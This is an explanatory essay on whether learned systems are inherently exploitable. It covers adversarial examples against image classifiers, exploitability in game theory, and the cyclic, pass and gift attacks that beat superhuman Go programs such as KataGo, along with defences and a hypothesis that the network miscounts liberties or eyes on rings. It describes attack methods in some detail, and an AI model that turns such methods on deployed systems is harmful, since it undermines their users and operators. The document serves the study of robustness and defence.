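# Are learned systems inherently exploitable? Theories of adversarial vulnerability and the Go exploits

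## What does it mean to call a learned system inherently exploitable?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called parameters, to examples or experience, rather than from rules written by hand. Image classifiers, chatbots and the strongest chess and Go programs are learned systems. Such systems can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on inputs chosen to make them fail. Since about 2013, researchers have documented this in neural networks that classify images, where a change too small to see can alter the answer. Since 2022, they have documented a seemingly similar failure in Go, where programs far stronger than any human professional lose to simple strategies that amateurs can beat.

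Researchers disagree about whether these failures are a defect of present methods or a consequence of learning itself. Part of the disagreement is about words. "Exploitable" has one technical meaning in image classification and another in game theory, and people use "inherent" for claims of very different strength.

### Attacks on a classifier

When a program is trained to label photographs, a loss function measures how far its answer for each photograph $x$ is from the correct label $y$, and an optimiser adjusts the program's parameters $\theta$ until the average loss is small. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the program is a classifier, a rule that turns any list of pixel values into a probability for each label.

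*Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Mądry and Kolter then add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005. The picture still looks like the same pig to a person, but the classifier now labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

The attacker chooses the noise by the same method that training uses to adjust the parameters, but holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) does this in a single step. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, then moves every value by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Against GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, $\varepsilon = 0.007$ was enough, which corresponds to the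 smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record. Random noise of that size mostly does nothing because the effects of different pixel changes cancel, whereas the attacker's changes all push the loss up. If a model adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift can be larger in a model with more inputs even though each pixel changes by the same amount.

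The altered pig is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. The most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (written $\ell_\infty$). Another is the straight-line distance between two images treated as points in space ($\ell_2$). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 per pixel value, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. These budgets are conventions. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that small rotations and shifts also fool classifiers, and a per-pixel budget does not capture them.

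"Gets it wrong" can also mean more than one thing. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) separates three definitions. An attack may count as a success when the model's answer changes, when the new answer differs from the true label of the original image, or when it differs from the true label of the altered image. The three nearly coincide for a picture of a pig with invisible noise added, since the altered picture still shows a pig, but they differ in proofs. Under the third definition, the attacker has to push the input into the model's *error region*, the set of all inputs on which the model is wrong, and a perfect classifier has no such region.

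*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may change each one within the budget. Researchers usually measure it by running particular attacks, so a published figure is normally a ceiling that a better attack could lower. The main way to raise it is *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

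$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part describes the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ within the allowed set $S$ that increases the loss the most. The outer part describes the trainer, who picks parameters that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, attacks each one using the current parameters, and updates the parameters on the attacked images. The trainer then repeats the process with new attacks, because the old ones were computed for the previous parameters.

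Adversarial training reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the main public leaderboard, with a budget of 8/255. The same model scores 93.6% on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Adversarial training therefore makes models more robust but lowers their ordinary accuracy somewhat, and it still leaves about a quarter of the images open to attack.

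### Attacks on a game player

A Go program is an agent, a system that chooses one action after another, and the vocabulary for attacking it comes from game theory. The strongest Go programs use the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero learns a *policy network*, which takes a board position and gives every possible move a probability, and a *value network*, which estimates the result of the game from the same position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). In both AlphaZero and KataGo, the open-source program at the centre of the Go attacks, these are two outputs ("heads") of a single network.

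The program usually runs a *tree search* before it moves, instead of immediately playing the move with the highest policy probability. Starting from the current position, it follows an imagined line of play, preferring moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, and have been examined few times. When the line reaches a new position, the program uses the network's value for that position to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Then it starts another line. After many rounds, it favours the move it has examined most. The policy limits how widely the program searches, and the value lets it assess a line without playing to the end of the game. The number of positions the program examines before a move is its number of *visits*, a measure of how much it searches.

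AlphaZero learns by *self-play*, training on games against copies of itself and never on human games. It starts with random parameters and uses search to choose the moves for both sides. Training then shifts the value output towards the actual result of the game and the policy output towards the moves the search favoured. Since search tends to find better moves than the raw policy, each round provides slightly better training data for the next.

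How good is the resulting player in the worst case? Go is a two-player zero-sum game: whatever one side gains, the other loses. In such a game every fixed strategy has a *best response*, the opposing strategy that does most damage to it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall of a strategy $\pi$ as

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

where $v^*$ is what optimal play guarantees and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is what $\pi$ earns against its best response $b(\pi)$. This is the *exploitability* of the strategy: how much it loses, compared with optimal play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. (Some papers average the figure over both players.)

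Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0.

| Opponent's reply | Wins | Ties | Loses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

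The best response is to play paper every time, which earns 0.25 per round. Mixing replies cannot do better, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what each reply earns alone. Playing each move a third of the time is optimal and guarantees an average of zero against any opponent. The rock-lover's exploitability is therefore 0.25.

Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, the rock-lover breaks even, as an optimal player would, so results against ordinary opponents can fail to show the weakness at all. A player can also beat a strong opponent and still be a terrible player. "Always paper" exploits the rock-lover but loses every round to "always scissors", so its own exploitability is 1, four times the rock-lover's.

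The same game shows why self-play might not remove such weaknesses. A learner that keeps switching to the best response against its latest self goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but is just as exploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play, but self-play may fail to converge in games with this circular structure. A common remedy, recommended in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to store past versions and train against those as well.

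Nobody can compute a best response in Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions. Wang and colleagues instead trained an *adversarial policy*, a strategy for beating one particular fixed opponent, the *victim*. The policy's results against the victim give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. But exploitability is a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Every Go program that falls short of perfect play has some weakness, and nobody expected perfection. A weakness would be surprising if it were easy to find, let an opponent win reliably and would not trouble a competent human.

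*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness in three ways. A robust agent should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of computing power to train an adversary that beats it, and, more speculatively, the agent should be able to overcome its weaknesses by thinking longer. None of these definitions includes a perturbation budget. An attacker in Go can play any legal move, even if the resulting position is far from a normal one.

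### Three strengths of "inherent"

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classification method is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; finding one takes too much data; finding one takes too much computation; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Merging the second and third reasons leaves three claims that someone might mean by "inherent". $R_\varepsilon(f)$ denotes the probability that a rule $f$ has an adversarial example within budget $\varepsilon$ of a random input.

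**No rule of any kind could be robust.** Here $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is large for every $f$, including rules that nobody could learn. Only a theorem about all classifiers, based on facts about the data and the attacker's budget, can establish this. Successful attacks on a thousand trained networks would not be enough, since those networks might share a fault that some other rule lacks. A single robust rule would refute the claim for its task, and Bubeck and colleagues point to an apparent example in people, who seem to classify images robustly with a low error rate. The claim also has no meaning until the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure are specified. Shafahi and colleagues (2018) call the title question of *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* "ill-posed" because the limits depend on all three. For example, an attacker with a large enough budget can paint over the object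 being classified.

If "inherently exploitable" means that no unexploitable strategy exists, the claim is false for finite two-player zero-sum games. Such a game always has an optimal strategy, which, as *Student of Games* (2021) puts it, "will not lose on expectation against any opponent". Go is such a game, so the Go programs' weaknesses must have another cause.

**A robust rule exists, but no feasible learner can find it.** Some $f$ has a small $R_\varepsilon$, yet every learning procedure with a realistic supply of examples and computing time returns a rule whose $R_\varepsilon$ is large. The evidence for this would be a lower bound, which is a proof either that any learner with fewer than some number of examples must fail, or that a fast robust learner would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and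 Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) adds a related case, in which a robust rule exists but takes too long to run. Such proofs need only one suitable constructed task, so they don't show whether photographs or Go positions resemble that task.

**Today's training does not find a robust rule.** This is the weakest claim. An experiment can support it directly by showing that robustness rises when only the training procedure changes and the data and network stay the same. A theorem could also support it by showing that the usual optimiser settles on a fragile rule where a robust one fits the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, but that training is not guaranteed to find it. Ordinary training minimises average loss and includes no attacker, so there was never much reason to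 expect it to produce robustness, as the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues argue.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% to 75%, so at least part of the vulnerability of image classifiers is of the third kind, which better training methods can cure. The rise does not show which kind the rest is. More data or computing power might ease the second kind, but the first can be avoided only by changing the task or restricting the attacker.

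### The argument from theory and Go to all agents

The theorems about classifiers and the games against Go programs come together in an argument for a sweeping conclusion:

1. Any system that learns from high-dimensional data, meaning inputs made up of very many numbers, must have errors that an attacker can exploit.
2. The Go programs are such systems, and the strategies that beat them exploit errors of this kind.
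3. The Go programs are an unusually hard target, being vastly superhuman, confined to one narrow game and trained against an opponent from the start. If they are exploitable, other learned agents are too.
4. Therefore all learned agents are exploitable.

If premise 1 were true as stated, the conclusion would follow for every agent with high-dimensional inputs, and the Go results would only illustrate it. If premise 1 holds only for some data, budgets or training methods, the argument depends more on premises 2 and 3 and becomes a generalisation from one game. Wang and colleagues generalise in this way when they write that success against KataGo "suggests that a broad swathe of other systems will be vulnerable". Their claim does not extend to all systems, and "suggests" is suitably tentative for evidence from one game.

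The theories are mainly rival attempts to establish premise 1. Geometric theorems are meant to establish its strongest form. They rest on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small. Here that set is usually the error region. Results on the data and computation that robust learning requires are meant to establish the middle form. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) argues that the cause is in the data: some patterns do predict the label, so ordinary training uses them, but an attacker can reverse them within the budget. This gives a version of the weakest form, as does work on which solutions the usual optimisers tend to find. The matter is unsettled even for images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks get easier as image resolution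 rises, but left open whether the main cause is geometry and data or the networks' architecture.

These theories give little direct support to premise 2. They mostly describe a small change to a single input, whereas a Go adversary uses legal moves over a whole game to reach a position that the victim misjudges. Whether both involve the same kind of error depends on what the attackers did to the Go programs and on what went wrong inside them.

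## How were superhuman Go programs beaten, and did defences hold?

The attacks on Go programs depend on a few rules. Black and White take turns to place a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, or pass. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it in one move.

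A group is permanently safe, or alive, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties and is captured at once. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. When two groups without two eyes surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is captured. Most of the attacks below depend on a race of this kind. One of them also depends on *superko*, a rule that prevents endless capturing and recapturing by banning any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

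The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each side then scores its stones plus the empty areas that only its stones border. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The computer rules in these experiments omit that step, so a dead stone left inside enemy territory usually stops the empty area around it from counting for the enemy.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

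Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. Their adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of this network, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it. The researchers had query access, so they could give the victim any position and read its output, but they could not see its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

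In self-play, a program's search can predict the opponent's replies from the program's own policy network, but that would be a mistake against a different player. The adversary's search changed only this step, drawing the victim's moves from the victim's policy network instead. This modelled the victim as if it did not search. A second version ran the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, which predicted its moves better but multiplied the computation by the victim's number of visits.

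The adversary started as a small network with random parameters, and a random player almost never beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish its old versions, so the adversary began against an early, weak one and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they let that version search, with 2 visits per move, then 4, and eventually 131,072.

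Training the main adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing power used to train the victim, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10%. The share matters because any Go program can be beaten by training a better one. Winning with far less computing power suggests that the adversary is exploiting a weakness in the victim instead, especially if the adversary plays Go badly.

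### The pass attack

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% as much compute as training the victim. The adversary takes one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where the victim easily surrounds them. By human standards, the scattered stones are dead and the victim is far ahead. The victim then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. The adversary scores its corner, while the victim gets nothing for the large areas that still contain stray enemy stones.

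This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 250 games and found that KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of about 135 points, although it was one move from losing by 86.

KataGo did lose by the rules it was set to play, and it had trained under those scoring rules among others. Some people suspected that it passed because of optional settings that make it end games as a human would, but Wang and colleagues had switched those settings off. A small amount of search largely removed the weakness. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An adversary that modelled KataGo's search still won 88% of games at that level, but only 8% at 16 visits.

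A hand-written patch removed the weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was provably its own. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the patch created a new weakness. In some standoffs, known as seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to steer the patched program into these standoffs, where the patch forbade it to pass.

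### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. In a game they analyse in detail, the adversary plays White and the victim plays Black, with 1,600 visits per move.

White opens poorly, and before move 10 the victim, Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board that any competent player would call dead. Elsewhere White plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. Black's stones surround the small group and join up into a ring, or cyclic group. At move 74, White begins to build a second wall outside the ring. This takes over 100 moves, and throughout Black could easily save the ring. In attacks of this kind, the simplest way to do so is usually to capture the small group inside, which has few liberties. Wang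 and colleagues think even someone a few months into the game might find a saving move, but Black never plays one. At move 189 White closes the trap, and Black loses the ring and its huge lead.

In a typical loss, the victim's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move earlier. The next section discusses why the network misjudges rings.

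| Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The victim in the first two rows had the passing patch. The adversary also won 97.3% of games against a victim without the patch at 4,096 visits, so the patch did not cause the vulnerability. The figures in the last two rows are rough because each is based on only 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is stronger than any human above about 128 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

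More search does help, but it takes a great deal of compute. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where, at 1,600 visits, it had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. By the end of its training, though, the adversary was setting traps further ahead, with the fatal mistake coming about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games against a million-visit victim, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

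### A bad player that beats a superhuman one

The adversary is still weak at Go. Wang and colleagues put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the team also beat it. In those games the adversary used KataGo's network to predict human moves, which may have hurt it a little, but the team doubts that a better model of people would have helped much.

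The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and almost anyone beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings measure ordinary strength and are calculated on the assumption that such cycles do not occur, so nobody could have predicted from KataGo's rating that it would lose to this opponent.

The weakness extends beyond a single network. With no further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a 17-kyu player should win no games. People transferred the attack far more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost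 guarantee a human professional the win. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

A person needs to know only the general plan, which is to build a small group, let the program surround it, surround that ring from outside, and hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring decides the game. The exact positions of the stones vary, so nobody can block the attack by memorising a sequence.

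### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training it against the attack in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tested the resulting networks and added two defences of their own, one that alternates rounds of attack and defence and one that uses a different type of network. They trained new adversaries against each finished defence. The table gives their results, along with those of Wang and colleagues' attack on Wu's first defended networks. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the victim.

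| Defended program | New attack | Adversary's wins (victim's visits) | Relative computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, small inner group | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
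| After nine rounds of defence | Cyclic, many stones in atari | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

**Hand-made positions.** Wu arranged for 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions with a cyclic attack under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 5.9% of games, even when KataGo did not search. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the defended networks, and its win rate recovered to the 47% in the table. Its win rate against the old, undefended KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had adapted to its new target rather than improved overall.

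Wu kept adding positions, but Tseng and colleagues still found a new cyclic attack against the December 2023 network, as well as the *gift attack*, which involves no ring. In the gift attack, the victim plays a needless stone that lets the adversary capture two. The victim could normally take one stone back immediately, but the adversary has arranged the board so that this recapture would recreate an earlier position. The superko rule forbids that, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko, and its network receives a marker on every move that the rule forbids. The gift would be pointless even without the rule. The attack quickly becomes less effective once the victim has more than about 1,000 visits.

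In February 2024 Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%, with the same number of visits as before. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 processor-days, less than 1% of the training used for the network it was attacking. The new version got KataGo to form a bigger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third try.

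If each patch stops only the attacks it was trained on, one response is to train against more attacks. Tseng and colleagues did this over nine rounds, starting from the undefended 2022 KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, they first trained the victim on a mix of 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest adversary, which they kept frozen. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary until it learned to beat the victim or used up its training budget.

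Each defence worked against the attacks the victim had trained on. The victim soon won over 95% of games against each new adversary at 256 visits, and usually beat all the earlier ones. But the ninth and last adversary, which the victim never trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It still built rings with a smaller group inside. The variants look nearly the same to a human, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against all.

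To check the result with an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds, the team trained another adversary from an early version that did not yet use rings, but it learned to use them too. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, any of which the victim could capture to escape, and then threatens to cut the ring at a weak joint. The victim protects the joint, which fills its own liberties, and loses the ring. The team lists this as a qualitatively new strategy on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but as a variant of the cyclic attack in the paper. The paper's label seems better, since the adversary still wins by capturing a ring.

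This attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and a third adversary showed almost the same drop. So the nine rounds gave some protection, at least against attackers with modest resources. They also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the defended program lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

Attacking also took 18 times as much computing power as defending. Tseng and colleagues draw some hope from this. Since defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power, a much faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually let defences cover enough of them. Nine rounds were too few to tell whether this would work.

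KataGo and the other programs beaten by the attack use *convolutional* networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information from across the board has to pass through many layers. Since a ring can cover a large area, this design was an obvious possible cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, a network that divides the board into small patches and can combine information from all of them in a single layer. They estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above them with 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals.

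The original adversary, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Most of the 467% in the table is compute used to train the original adversary. The further training alone took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for the victim. Pelrine found this program the easiest of the defended ones to beat by hand.

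The team also tested versions of the transformer saved during its training and found that it became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it got stronger at ordinary Go. This is evidence against the hope that further self-play alone will fix the problem.

### A hybrid network and newer versions of KataGo

A pure transformer may simply be a poor design for Go. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues compared ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, with a purely convolutional network of the same depth. They trained both on the same million games between strong human players.

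Both networks played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings, which came from the games published by Wang and colleagues and already had a ring on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its 720 games and ResTNet lost 23.91%. ResTNet also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning the points in and around a ring. Because the two networks had the same training data, the change of design probably explains the difference.

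It is less clear how much protection this provides. ResTNet faced an adversary trained to beat KataGo, and Ju and colleagues report no attack trained against ResTNet itself. Every defence in the table also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones. A loss rate of 24% against an old adversary is, if anything, worse than KataGo's own record after a few months of training on hand-made positions, although the 24 openings put the defender in trouble from the start. Both networks were small, had learned from human games instead of self-play, and had shown their ordinary strength only against small, early versions of KataGo. The experiment is evidence that network design affects how well a program reads rings, but it does not establish that a hybrid would survive a determined attacker.

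KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design in May 2024, the same month that the last network attacked by Tseng and colleagues was released. The team did not test the larger networks because its modified copy of KataGo would have needed extra engineering to run them. The win rates above therefore apply only to particular networks from 2022 to 2024. Later networks are stronger in ordinary play, but this does not show how they would fare against an adversary trained to beat them.

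## What goes wrong inside the Go programs?

The leading explanation comes from Wu, who gave it in an online discussion in early 2023. He thinks KataGo's network has learned to count a group's liberties or eyes in a way that works for nearly every group in ordinary play but gives far too high a total for a group that closes into a large ring. The program would then overestimate the safety of its ring and play elsewhere instead of saving it. Search doesn't correct the error until it reaches the capture itself, because the same network evaluates the positions before that.

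### How a correct count goes wrong on a ring

Information crosses a convolutional network from neighbour to neighbour, layer by layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Training adjusts every layer to reduce the final error, and it could produce a simple scheme in which the layers pass running totals of liberties along connected stones, separately in each direction.

In a row of four stones, A to D, A touches one liberty and C touches two. The total moving right from each stone is its own liberties plus the total arriving from the left. Leftward totals work the same way.

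| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own liberties | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total arriving from the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total arriving from the right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every stone ends up with the correct total, 3. The scheme works because the total arriving from one side includes nothing from the other side. This is also true in a tree, which is a group whose branches never join up with each other.

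Suppose sixteen stones form a hollow square, five on a side, again with three liberties that each touch one stone. A total travelling clockwise returns to its starting point after sixteen steps and continues, adding the same three liberties on each lap. Another total does the same anticlockwise. After $k$ laps, the two totals at a stone with no liberties of its own add up to $2kL$, where $L$ is the true number of liberties.

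Replacing one corner stone with an enemy stone turns the ring into a bent chain of fifteen, and the count is correct again. Any enemy group inside the square stays shut in, because stones connect only along the grid lines and the new stone does not join it.

| Steps | Sum on the closed ring | Sum on the cut ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 32 | 12 | 3 |
| 48 | 18 | 3 |

The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for at least two laps of this ring.

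To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties a total already includes. A routine that searches a graph likewise has to mark the places it has visited, or it will work on trees but go wrong on loops. Wu contrasts two rules that the network might learn. One counts the different empty points that touch the group, and the other passes a sum from stone to stone without recording which points it already includes. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second takes less memory to compute, and ordinary games contain very few positions where the two give different results. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such rings are common in training games.

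The example simplifies what a strong network needs to know. KataGo has no need to count liberties itself, because, as Wang and colleagues note, a hand-written routine supplies the counts as an input. But the outcome of a capturing race depends on how many moves the opponent needs, which can be more than the number of liberties if some of them take a preparatory move to fill. It also depends on eyes, and Wu thinks they are the better place to look for the fault. If the network counts a single eye twice as information about it travels round a ring-shaped group, the group appears to have two. Groups with two eyes live in practically every training game, whatever surrounds them, so this mistake would make the network nearly certain that the group is safe. An inflated liberty count would have a less predictable effect, since a group with many liberties can still die if its neighbours are stronger.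 KataGo's 99% confidence in doomed positions therefore fits the eye explanation slightly better.

### Cutting the ring

The best evidence that the ring itself matters is that KataGo stopped misjudging positions when Wu edited them to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside.

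In the same discussion, a Go player doubted that the counting explanation could be complete, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so his hypothesis predicts KataGo's success on them.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with tighter controls. In one constructed position, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones to complete or break a ring. The swap left the score, the liberty counts, the fate of every group and the best next moves unchanged, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. They got the same result in a position from a real game by changing the colour of a single stone, which altered the score by at most one point.

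In some of the adversary's games, the victim misjudged a ring with one stone still missing. The double-counting hypothesis, taken literally, doesn't explain this, because an incomplete ring is a chain and should be safe from double counting. But strong players treat two stones as connected if the opponent cannot separate them, and the network may do the same. It would then treat an incomplete ring as complete if the opponent could not stop it from closing. This is a reasonable revision to the hypothesis, but nobody has tested it.

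Three programs trained independently of KataGo also badly misjudged rings when Wu entered test positions into them by hand: Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. So the original adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo do not mean that those programs understand rings better. Wu thinks the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had trained against KataGo, with differences in playing style contributing a little.

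Differences in style can hide a shared misjudgement, even between versions of one program. Partway through training, Wang and colleagues' adversary began to lose more often to an early, weak version of KataGo while still beating later ones. The early version apparently did not understand the trap any better. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive captures, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the threatened group. A stronger player wastes fewer moves on defence and so depends more on judging correctly when a defence is needed. This might partly explain why Tseng and colleagues' transformer became easier to exploit as it improved.

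### Has anyone found the counting mechanism?

No interpretability study has confirmed this account. Wu was over 70% confident that it is qualitatively right, and said he had no explicit evidence for the simpler counting rule. The ring-cutting tests show which feature of a position triggers the error, but not what the network computes from that feature. Other faulty procedures could be just as sensitive to a closed loop.

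The closest anyone has come to finding what goes wrong is an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who compared KataGo's activations in pairs of positions, one with a ring and one without. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer. Each layer of KataGo has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly over the whole board. The same channels differed when the team gave one ring position to two networks, one from before KataGo's training on rings and one from after. When they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, the channels did not react.

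That finding locates an effect of the fault, but perhaps not its source. Other measurements showed the two networks diverging from around layer 21, and Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may only be where the problem shows most clearly. These channels change across the whole board, not just along the ring, so they may carry something like a judgment of who is winning, with the count happening in earlier layers. To confirm Wu's mechanism, someone would have to find numbers along the ring that grow from layer to layer as a running total passes around it, and show that correcting them corrects the evaluation.

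Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's internals, said in the discussion with Wu that she had not examined the attack. She said a group working on a related liberty-counting problem had not got very far, but she thought a rough answer was probably not hard to get.

### Is convolution to blame?

When Wu proposed his explanation, he knew of nobody who had tried a transformer in Go, and he was unsure whether one would have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues then built one, and it also lost to attacks that used rings. It misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where they cannot be very long. A transformer does not have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause.

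This is right if "the cause" means something without which the fault would not occur. Convolution could still make the fault worse, and an experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that it does. They gave both of their networks an extra output that predicts the final owner of each point, from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and measured the average squared error on rings. The purely convolutional network scored 2.58 and the hybrid 1.07. The largest possible error is 4, and a network that output 0 everywhere, favoring neither side, would score 1. So the convolutional network was confidently wrong, while the hybrid was on average about as far off as a network that always output 0. The hybrid is a real improvement, but it is still far from judging rings correctly.

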